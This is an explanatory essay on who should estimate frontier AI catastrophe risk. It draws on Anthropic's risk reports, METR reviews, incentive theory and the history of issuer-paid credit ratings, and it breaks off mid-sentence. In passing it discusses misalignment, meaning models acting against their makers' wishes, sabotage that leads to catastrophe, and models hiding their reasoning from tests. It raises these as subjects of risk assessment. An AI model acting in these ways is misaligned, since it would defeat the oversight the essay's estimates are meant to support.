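# Independent versus developer-produced estimates of frontier AI catastrophe risk

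## What a catastrophe risk estimate is and who can produce one

A catastrophe risk estimate is a judgement, expressed as a number or on a verbal scale, of how likely an AI system, or AI as a whole, is to cause harm on a stated, very large scale within a stated time. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, publish estimates about their own products. Academics, forecasters, government bodies and some of the developers' own staff also publish estimates. Legislators and insurers may find these estimates hard to act on because they often answer different questions, and many come from people who gain or lose depending on the answer.

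In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the danger of misalignment, roughly the danger that a model acts in ways its makers would reject if they fully understood them. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Less than four weeks later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI could kill all humans. Fortune (2026) quoted his estimate: "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade."

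The two statements are compatible, and Hubinger may well hold both views. Anthropic was rating one kind of danger from its own models that existed on July 15, 2026. Hubinger was talking about every developer, systems that nobody has built yet, and any way AI might kill everyone.

### The four parts of an estimate

To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know the harm threshold (how bad an outcome must be to count), the period, the systems covered, and whether the figure is for absolute or marginal risk. Publicly stated estimates often omit some of these. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, but the article gives no period for his estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really,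 really badly", without specifying a period or a harm threshold. Amodei's higher figure does not make him more pessimistic than Hinton, because many outcomes that are really bad would leave most people alive.

The annual risk implied by an estimate depends on the period it covers. If the danger is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk over five years is about 2% a year.

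Thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe differ by many orders of magnitude. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise in 2022, set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Anthropic gives no number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework under which it writes its risk reports, describes catastrophic risk as harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company expressly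 declines to adopt a statutory definition. For misalignment, the policy addresses the risk that sabotage by an AI system makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, so the deaths may come years after the act being assessed.

Harms of very different severity can also meet the same threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which specialists answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Its 272 experts assigned at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm over five years to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths and a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The result is alarming if it refers to deaths, but for a risk such as inequality or environmental harm, most of the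 estimated probability could easily come from financial losses.

Absolute risk is the whole risk that a system poses, and marginal risk is the part it adds to what would exist without it. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and having at least one of them on the market raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If one model were withdrawn, the attacker would use another, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Yet withdrawing all five would cut the chance of an attack by two thirds. Marginal estimates therefore do not add up to the total, and a regulator who received five honest reports of no marginal risk would learn almost nothing about how much danger the industry creates.

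This matters now because Anthropic has changed which measure of risk its commitments are based on. Earlier versions of its policy required it to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the new policy as a promise by Anthropic to be candid about models that pose absolute risk but add little marginal risk. In a later commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he found that the August report covered both kinds of risk.

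### Things that resemble an estimate

A capability test measures what a system can do under set conditions, for instance whether it can complete a research task or explain a step in making a pathogen. Estimating the probability of catastrophe takes further assumptions about who will use the system, what safeguards are in place and what happens if they fail. A model can therefore pass a capability threshold while the estimated risk remains low. Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold for AI that automates AI research, which the company would consider crossed if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but still thought it plausible that the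 models had passed the company's early warning threshold. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. Axios reported that Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of its strongest internal model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

A risk tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept. Buhl and colleagues gave an illustrative example in which a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 1 in 10 million a year. Applying a tolerance to an actual system requires an estimate of that system's risk, which a different party can produce. There are good reasons to separate the two tasks, since a developer that controls both can always adjust the tolerance or the estimate so that its system passes.

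The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. These grades don't rank companies by the risk they pose, because a company with excellent procedures and an extremely capable model may still pose more risk than a careless company whose model can do very little.

A review of a developer's estimate is not itself an independent estimate, though the two are easily confused. A reviewer starts from the developer's argument and asks whether the evidence supports it. The reviewer can find that evidence inadequate and still agree with the conclusion about the risk, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion that the risk was "very low". It accepted the conclusion because of other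 evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, makes a similar distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) between confirmation, where outsiders check a developer's work within the developer's framework, and robustness assessment, where they apply methods of their own choosing.

### Producers and what they lack

The producer of an estimate needs information, skill and freedom from a stake in the answer, and no current producer fully has all three. The information is mostly private: how the developer trained the system, what the system did in internal use, and which safeguards failed and how often. Skill means both technical knowledge and practice in turning uncertain evidence into probabilities, and a producer may have one without the other. Freedom from a stake means that the producer's finances and reputation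 do not depend on the answer.

The developer has the most information and plenty of technical skill, but it lacks independence because it wants to use and sell the system it is judging. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the new risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Developers also know much less about rival models, or about the people who might want to misuse a model, than they know about their own model.

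A reviewer engaged by a developer sees what the developer chooses to show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR's November review of the section on automated research drew on much more non-public data. Anthropic could still make redactions, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Such terms can improve quickly, but the developer still decides whether to grant them.

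An independent assessor reaches its own estimate by its own method and publishes what it likes, but it often lacks information. From outside, it can test a released product but cannot see an internal-only model or read the logs of a training run. It can ask for more access, but usually has to accept conditions on what it may publish in return. The Frontier Model Forum also found few organisations able to do rigorous work of this kind.

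Government bodies, including the AI safety institutes that test advanced systems, do not sell models. They can also use classified information about weapons and the groups that seek them, which companies usually cannot obtain. However, they typically lack skilled staff, because the people they need can earn far more at the firms being assessed. They are also not always disinterested, since a government may want its own country's AI industry to get ahead of its rivals.

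Forecasting panels are strong in forecasting skill. Some recruit superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate. Others recruit subject experts and combine their answers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure of which the Delphi method is one form. Panels mostly work from public material, which limits how well they can answer questions about a particular model. An intergovernmental panel, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, gathers scientists to assess published research for many governments. It has breadth and a kind of authority that no company has, but the research it relies on lags behind the technology, and the governments behind it may have an interest in how the summary is worded.

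In other dangerous industries, developers and outside parties already share the work of assessing risk. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, which nuclear power and aviation have long used. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides, presuming the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. For the longer run, Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties with authority over all the relevant developers determine whether each one's safety argument is adequate.

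### Calibration and events that have never happened

People can judge a weather forecaster by their track record, so they don't need to argue about the forecaster's stakes or access. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, the forecaster is well calibrated. A scoring rule turns such a record into a number. The most common one, the Brier score, uses the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

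Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. That tenfold difference could decide whether a government permits a system. After a year without a catastrophe, their Brier scores would be 0.000001 and 0.0001, both nearly a perfect zero. A third forecaster who said a catastrophe was impossible would score exactly zero every year until one happened.

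Waiting longer does little to show which forecaster is right. Suppose someone initially gives equal trust to two forecasters who put the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and 1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should favour the more optimistic forecaster by odds of only (0.999 / 0.99)¹⁰, or about 1.09 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 such years. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is plainly false for a technology that changes every few months. One catastrophe would shift the odds tenfold towards the more pessimistic forecaster, but too late to be of much use, and nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts if the catastrophe were extinction.

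Ratings in words are even harder to test than numerical estimates, which events could at least show to be wrong. A rating of "low" doesn't specify a frequency, so no series of events could show that it was badly calibrated.

Forecasters' skill at estimating catastrophe risk can only be checked indirectly. They can answer questions that resolve within months, about the next model's abilities or the number of serious incidents, and people can then give more weight to those who did well. It is uncertain whether skill on such questions carries over to unprecedented ones, and hard to see what would settle it. A deeper problem, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats as central, is that analysts have not thought of many of the possible catastrophes and so cannot assign them probabilities. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group estimate their likelihood and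 damage, as an insurer's underwriters would. thezvi made a related complaint about Anthropic's August report, which examines eight pathways from misalignment to disaster. Good defences against those eight, which the company had already planned for, are weak evidence about the danger from pathways it left out.

### A worked example

Many estimates break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. The figures below are invented, and concern one developer's model and a biological attack that kills more than a million people.

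| Step | Invented probability | Who is best placed to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| In a given year, a capable group makes a serious attempt and turns to the model for help | 5% | A government body, which may have intelligence on such groups |
| The safeguards fail and the group gets the help it needs | 10% | The developer, from its logs and tests, with an engaged reviewer to check its reasoning and an independent assessor to attack the safeguards by its own methods |
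| The attack, with that help, kills more than a million people | 2% | A forecasting panel that includes biologists, working from an intergovernmental panel's survey of the evidence |

The absolute risk by this route is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year. If rival models would have given the same help in nine cases out of ten, the marginal risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. Both figures are far above Buhl and colleagues' illustrative tolerance of 1 in 10 million, even though that tolerance was for a much smaller event.

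Anthropic's August report also uses three factors for misalignment: the chance that a given form of misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Together they give an expected amount of harm instead of a probability. thezvi called this calculation an accounting identity, true by definition and helpful only to someone who can measure the parts. The same is true of the calculation in the table. If each of the table's three figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could lie anywhere between about 1 in 270,000 and 1 in 370.

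Splitting the steps among producers can lead to errors, because each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A group that gets past the safeguards is probably more capable than the average group that tries. If the forecasting panel considers the average group, it may estimate 2% when the right figure for the groups that get through is 10%, which would make the yearly risk 1 in 2,000.

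## What incentive theory predicts about self-produced estimates

A developer that estimates the risk of its own product usually gains if the estimate is low. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled what someone with a stake in the answer will tell people who know about that stake, mostly with salesmen, expert advisers and credit-rating agencies in mind. These models apply to AI only as far as their assumptions hold there.

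*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this work into models of verifiable disclosure, in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie, and models of "cheap talk", in which it can say anything. A developer's risk report contains both kinds of statement. An outsider with enough access can check a test score by rerunning the test, but nobody can check the judgement that the remaining risk is "low".

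### Why an interested expert is vague

The basic cheap-talk model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Sobel stresses in his lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) that neither side's payoff depends on the message itself, so a lie hurts the sender only if it leads the receiver to take an action that is worse for the sender.

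Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to set the strictness of its rules equal to the danger, and the developer always wants rules 0.1 less strict. (These numbers are invented.) If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model stood at 0.6 would report 0.5. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 back, the developer would then subtract 0.2, and so on, until the regulator could learn nothing from exact figures.

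A developer can still convey some information with two words, "low" for any value up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator sets strictness at the midpoint of each range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer at exactly 0.7 would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Developers below 0.7 do better by saying "low" and those above it by saying "high". They therefore use both words honestly, but "low" covers seven tenths of the scale.

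With this much disagreement, the regulator could not believe a third word. If the developer wanted rules only 0.02 less strict than the regulator did, five words would be believable. If it wanted them at least 0.25 less strict, the regulator would learn nothing from what it said. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in general, the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

In this model, the regulator loses detail about the risk but is not misled on average, whereas people usually expect a self-serving estimate to understate the risk. The verbal ratings that developers publish look a lot like the model's intervals, but this is weak evidence of strategy, since a developer that had no idea of the number would also use words.

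The result also depends on the regulator being able to work out how to respond once it knows the danger. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) studied a receiver who faces many possible actions with largely unknown effects. They found an equilibrium in which the expert gets exactly the outcome it would choose if it made the decision itself. A receiver who doesn't know what the alternatives would do can't easily correct a slanted recommendation. AI policy resembles this complex case more than the simple one. The outcome is efficient in their model, which counts only the two parties' interests, but an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the developer and the regulator.

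### When silence counts as bad news

Theory gives much more reason to trust self-reports when outsiders can verify the claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or say "at least" some number, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the fullest boxes have reason to disclose first, then those with the next fullest, and so on down.

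If readers assumed the worst about any results an AI developer withheld, regulators would hardly need to compel disclosure. A developer would publish its results on bioweapons, for example, because leaving them out would look as bad as reporting the worst possible results.

But it requires a seller who knows the truth, buyers suspicious enough to assume the worst, and claims that are easy to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too imprecise to verify. A "low" risk rating is much more like the doctor's claim.

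Full disclosure also depends on buyers knowing when the seller is withholding something. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The salesman discloses everything only because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a risk report usually can't verify this. If the report contains no test of whether a model can hide its reasoning, the developer may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it.

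Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's many facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and its summary has room for ten. A reader who follows Milgrom's logic should assume that the other 30 results were no better than the worst of the ten, but few readers of a summary do this.

Adding an outside assessor does not always help either. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that when disclosing information harms the party that does it, for instance by giving away trade secrets, one party's openness can lead another to say less. The receiver can then end up worse off with an extra source. When concealing or falsifying information is what puts a party at a disadvantage, one party's openness encourages others to disclose more. This seems a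 good reason to include penalties for concealment in any scheme of outside review.

### Choosing among honest raters

A developer can also hire someone else to produce the estimate. If it can hire several assessors and publish only one result, the published figure will be biased even if every assessor is honest.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modelled how selective disclosure biases credit ratings. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased rating, and the issuer (the firm selling the asset) sees several ratings and discloses the most favourable. If the asset is simple, the ratings are nearly the same and the issuer gains little by shopping around. As assets become more complex, the ratings spread out and the most favourable one moves further from the truth. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that growing complexity triggered the bias, because issuers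 had paid for ratings since the 1970s and payment alone could not explain why the bias appeared so late.

Suppose a model's true risk is 1% and three honest assessors put it at 0.9%, 1% and 1.1%. Publishing the lowest figure does little harm. But if the risk is so poorly understood that their estimates are 0.2%, 1% and 5%, the developer can publish an honest estimate that is a fifth of the true risk. Estimates of AI catastrophe risk differ by more than this, so shopping for a low estimate could do more damage here than it did in finance. A reader who knew there were three assessors would discount the published figure, so the number of assessors matters as well as their honesty.

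### When reputation keeps a rater honest

Fear of being caught may deter a rater from flattering its client. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) works out when it does. In the paper's model, an agency privately receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating, and it never pays for a bad one. If the agency knowingly overrates an investment that then defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on.

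The agency therefore compares the fee with the expected cost to its reputation, which is the chance of being caught times the future profits it would lose. Suppose its signal is right 90% of the time, a bad investment defaults 20% of the time, and its future profits are worth $10 million. If the signal is bad and the agency lies, its chance of being caught is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, so the expected cost is $1.8 million. The agency rates honestly if the fee is below that and inflates the rating if the fee is above it.

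If the default is replaced with a catastrophe that a bad AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing, and everything else stays the same, the expected cost falls to $9,000. The agency's future profits would have to be worth $2 billion to keep it honest at a fee of $1.8 million. The same comparison applies to a developer that rates itself, with the profits from release in place of the fee. Reputation is a weaker incentive for honesty about catastrophes than about frequent failures, because catastrophes are rare.

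The model also assumes that a default reveals for certain whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues themselves call "somewhat extreme". A disaster would not show that an earlier 1% estimate was dishonest, because an event with a 1% chance sometimes happens.

The model's other predictions are equally discouraging for AI. Agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value, as in a boom. They also favour clients who bring them a lot of business, and an assessor of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients. In a two-period version, the agency always inflates ratings in the second period, because it has no future business to protect. A developer that expects the next two years to decide who wins the market may likewise see little reason to protect its reputation.

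Competition among agencies can make matters worse, since it gives issuers more chances to shop for a favourable rating. Bolton and colleagues favour making issuers pay before the rating is known and publishing every rating they order. The agency then gains nothing by inflating a rating, and the issuer can't hide a bad one. However, an agency that has already been paid may also stop working hard. If nobody can check its effort, its best choice is the cheapest method, which in the model is no more informative than a coin toss. Someone therefore has to check the agency's methods too, and the same applies to AI assessors paid from a common fund.

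### The case for letting developers estimate

There is still a serious case for self-assessment. The developer knows its own system better than anyone, and because it is liable for harm, it has a financial incentive to get the answer right. It may also learn from doing the analysis. An engineer who has to write down how a safeguard could fail may find a flaw and fix it the same day, while an outsider's report may arrive months later at a company that has come to regard safety as the outsider's job.

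The developer has knowledge about the risk, but the public learns only what the developer conveys. In the cheap-talk example, the regulator received only one of two possible words, even though the developer knew the exact level of danger.

A developer also partly chooses what it knows. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Sobel and Crawford's model so that the sender has to pay for information before it communicates. The sender then studies the problem in less detail instead of learning things it would withhold. A developer can likewise report everything it found after deliberately limiting its investigation. An outsider who checks only whether the report matches the developer's files would not detect this.

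Liability works well for ordinary accidents. Grossman shows that a warranty can stand in for claims that buyers can't verify. For example, a carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion causes a catastrophe with $10 trillion of damage, it can pay at most 5% of that, so it has reason to treat the danger as a twentieth of its true size. Requiring insurance would help with smaller disasters, mainly because an insurer would then make its own risk estimate with its own money at stake.

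Liability also gives a company more reason to make an accurate estimate privately than to publish one. If a plaintiff could use a published figure of 5% in court, the company's lawyers have a strong reason to prefer a vague word instead of a number.

The strongest argument for self-produced estimates is that developers learn about their systems by doing the analysis, which is a good reason to require them to do it. But their engineers will find the same flaws whether or not the company's own figure becomes the official one. A developer can analyse its system and then give the analysis to an independent party, which decides the published estimate.

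Telling readers about the developer's stake is easier than any of this, but it may not be enough. In experiments on expert recommendations, Chung and Harbaugh found that most subjects had a limited aversion to lying and that decision makers only partly discounted slanted advice. Disclosing the expert's incentives could improve communication without making the advice unbiased.

### How an independent body can be biased

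An assessor with no shares in a developer may still gain from a high estimate, because alarm can attract money. A nonprofit whose donors worry about extinction, or a government institute whose budget grows with the perceived threat, may be reluctant to report that the danger is small. People who already think the risk is high are also more likely to take jobs assessing it, so estimates may be biased upward even if funding doesn't influence anyone.

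Officials who approve AI systems have a reason to be too cautious. They would be blamed for permitting a system that causes a disaster, but are rarely blamed for delaying one that would have helped discover new medicines. An expert who wants people to listen next time may hold back a startling estimate, whether high or low.

Capture by a developer pushes an assessor's risk estimate down. An assessor that needs the developer's permission for its next round of access may soften its findings, and so may staff who hope to work for the developer. Upward pressures on the estimate can partly offset these, but will not necessarily cancel them.

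### Bias against information

A biased insider's estimate can be compared with a poorly informed outsider's by mean squared error, a standard measure of total inaccuracy. It equals the bias squared plus the spread squared, where the spread is the standard deviation of the random error that remains after accounting for bias. The figures here are invented, and errors are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. An estimate with a bias of 0.5 is typically too low by a factor of about three, so a true risk of 1% appears as 0.32%. A spread of 0.3 means that the estimate is commonly off by a factor of two in either direction.

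| Who estimates | Bias | Spread | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Unbiased outsider with fair access | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Unbiased outsider with poor access | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The outsider with fair access does better than the developer, but the one with poor access does worse. The outsider and the developer do equally well when the outsider's spread is about 0.58. Independence therefore helps only when the outsider has enough information, so an argument for outside estimates is also partly an argument for giving outsiders access.

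An outsider's own bias can also cancel its advantage. With a spread of 0.5, an outsider that exaggerates by more than 0.3 on the log scale, a factor of two, does worse than the developer. If three unbiased outsiders with that spread make independent errors, averaging their estimates on the log scale cuts the mean squared error to 0.08. But if the developer controls publication and releases only the lowest estimate, the mean squared error is about 0.32, and almost all the benefit of using outsiders is lost.

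If readers knew that the developer's bias was exactly 0.5, they could add it back, and the remaining error would be 0.09, lower than that of either single outsider. But if their guess at the bias is typically wrong by more than 0.4, the outsider with fair access is again more accurate. Readers have no track record of catastrophes from which to learn the bias, and a developer that expects them to correct for it may lower its figure further.

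Squared error also penalises an estimate that is ten times too low no more heavily than one that is ten times too high. In a decision about whether to release a model, the underestimate may do far more harm, which would be a reason to prefer the outsider's estimate.

### Comparing two developers

Comparing two developers' estimates is harder, because it matters whether both have the same bias. Suppose developer A's model has a true risk of 2% and developer B's has 1%, and that A understates its risk by 0.8 on the logarithmic scale and B by 0.2.

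| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2% | 1% |
| Risk each developer reports | 0.32% | 0.63% |
| Risk reported by one assessor who understates both by 0.5 | 0.63% | 0.32% |

The self-reports reverse the order of the two developers, making the more dangerous one look twice as safe as the other. The single assessor's figures are also too low, by a factor of three, but they keep both the order and the ratio because a bias shared by both estimates cancels when they are compared. In general, the order reverses when the difference between the biases exceeds the true gap in risk, as it does here, where the biases differ by 0.6 and the true gap is 0.3.

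Random errors do not cancel in this way. If each self-report also has a spread of 0.3 and the errors follow a bell curve, the self-reports rank the two developers correctly about 24% of the time. One assessor with a spread of 0.5 and the same bias towards both firms ranks them correctly about 66% of the time. Even an assessor with a spread of 0.7, who did worse than the developer at estimating a single risk, ranks them correctly about 62% of the time. This is still not much better than guessing, so a regulator should be cautious about favouring B over A based on one assessor's estimates when the true gap may be only a factor of two.

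Developers' biases probably do differ, and in an unhelpful way, because the developer with most to gain from a low figure is often the one with the riskiest product or the least money. Similarly, banks short of capital have tended to report lower risks. A public ranking based on self-reports would also put more candid developers at a disadvantage. B, which understated its risk by less, would look worse than A, and B's managers would have a reason to understate the risk more in their next report.

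The bias cancels only if the assessor treats firms A and B alike. The assessor won't do this if A pays it and B does not, or if B grants access that A refuses.

A constant bias also cancels out when people compare one developer's reports with each other. If Anthropic's bias stayed roughly constant between February and August 2026, the change in its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" is informative even if both ratings were too favourable. The change is also easier to believe because it goes against the company's apparent interest. But readers can't infer from it whether Anthropic's models are more or less dangerous than a rival's.

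## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since the 1970s, the largest agencies have taken most of their fees from the borrowers they rate, an arrangement called issuer-pays because the borrower issues the bond. Agencies switched to it at different times, and a new competitor grew faster in some industries than in others, so researchers can compare ratings made under different incentives. They can also check the ratings against later defaults.

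### How agencies rate bonds

A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds approaches a rating agency, whose analysts study its accounts, its existing debts and any confidential information it provides. The agency then publishes a grade, which investors can read for free. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA down to D, for a borrower in default. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as "investment grade", and the rest are speculative, or "junk". A company with a better grade pays less interest.

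S&P's standard fee in 2008 was up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). A company borrowing $1 billion might thus pay $425,000. S&P and its main rival, Moody's, rate almost every corporate bond sold to the US public whether or not the company pays, but they consider its confidential information only if it does.

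Issuers have much more control over the ratings of structured debt. To make a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the pool is risky. Before asking for a rating, the bank can run the agency's software and change the size of the tranches until it is satisfied with the results. If the bank and the agency cannot agree, the bank can pay a small fee and go to another agency. Agencies that the bank hasn't hired usually lack the data to publish a rating.

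### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909, and for decades rating agencies made their money by selling manuals to investors. Moody's never had more than four employees between 1920 and 1935, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021), a history of how ratings entered US securities law. Moody's started charging corporate issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One explanation for the timing is that cheap photocopiers let subscribers pass the ratings on to people who had not paid. The new fees also paid for more work, and by 1995 S&P had 800 analysts and Moody's had 560.

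Regulators had relied on ratings for a generation by the time of the switch. A 1936 rule limited American banks to bonds rated investment grade by recognised manuals. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the idea to stockbrokers, who needed less capital to hold a bond if a "nationally recognized" agency rated it well. Smith and Wright found that SEC officials had argued among themselves about whether to endorse agencies that issuers paid. Rules for pension funds and insurers later used the same ratings.

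A rating could now be valuable to an issuer even if no investor believed it, because it determined who was allowed to buy the bond. Some legal scholars argue that this let the agencies become less accurate without losing customers. The economic historian Richard Sylla considers the 1975 rule a minor detail and thinks critics undervalue the analysts' work.

### What happened when S&P switched

For about four years, Moody's charged issuers and S&P did not. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The increase cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which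 saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Because Moody's ratings of the same bonds served as the benchmark, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the rise.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the conflict of interest caused the increase.

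Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and reached a much more favourable conclusion. He compared how ratings changed at agencies that had adopted issuer payment and at agencies that had not. After the switch, issuer-paid agencies predicted defaults more accurately and earlier than before, relative to investor-paid ones. Firms they were more optimistic about tended to be more profitable later. When the two kinds of agency disagreed, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the bond also tended to be smaller, which usually means that traders are less afraid of dealing with someone better informed. Bonsall's explanation is that issuers are more willing to share private information with an agency when they have a contract with it.

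Bonsall has the stronger argument about accuracy, because higher ratings that were pure flattery should have made default harder to predict. His explanation is less certain, since the extra analysts could have produced the same improvement without any new information from issuers. His result also doesn't rule out some flattery, because S&P may have become biased while reducing its random error. The selective rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found fits either flattery or better information from issuers, since a firm with a poor public record and good private news has the most to gain from sharing that news.

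### What competition did to ratings

S&P and Moody's dominated the credit rating business until a third issuer-paid agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to test whether competition improved S&P's and Moody's ratings between 1995 and 2006.

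They found the reverse. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), S&P and Moody's rated firms 0.19 of a step higher on average, as if one firm in five had moved up a step, for example from A- to A. The ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields. The effect on predicting default was larger. Firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

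Difficulty in predicting default doesn't seem to explain the result, because accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Fitch's growth in each industry was partly predictable from its market share in 1995, and Becker and Milbourn used these predictions to reduce the influence of later events. Ratings shopping can't explain much of the result either, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly every bond whether or not the issuer wanted them to. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause is that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring.

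Concern for reputation seems to improve ratings more when a mistake is easy to see. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes research by Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues on 537 companies between 2003 and 2015. The team examined the part of each rating that came from analysts' judgement rather than the company's finances. Ratings were more accurate, timely and conservative for riskier companies, where a generous rating soon followed by bankruptcy would embarrass the agency. Bonsall says this counters the view that agencies simply cater to their clients, but accepts that issuer payment can still lead to some wrong ratings.

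### When analysts overrode their models

The worst failures came in structured debt. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) uses one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs. It compares the share of each CDO that the agency's main model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

In Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft, which covers deals issued between 1997 and 2007, 84% of the adjustments were upward. On average they added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche. Experienced managers, insurance and other protections did not explain them. The model's results differed widely between deals, and the adjustments hid much of the difference:

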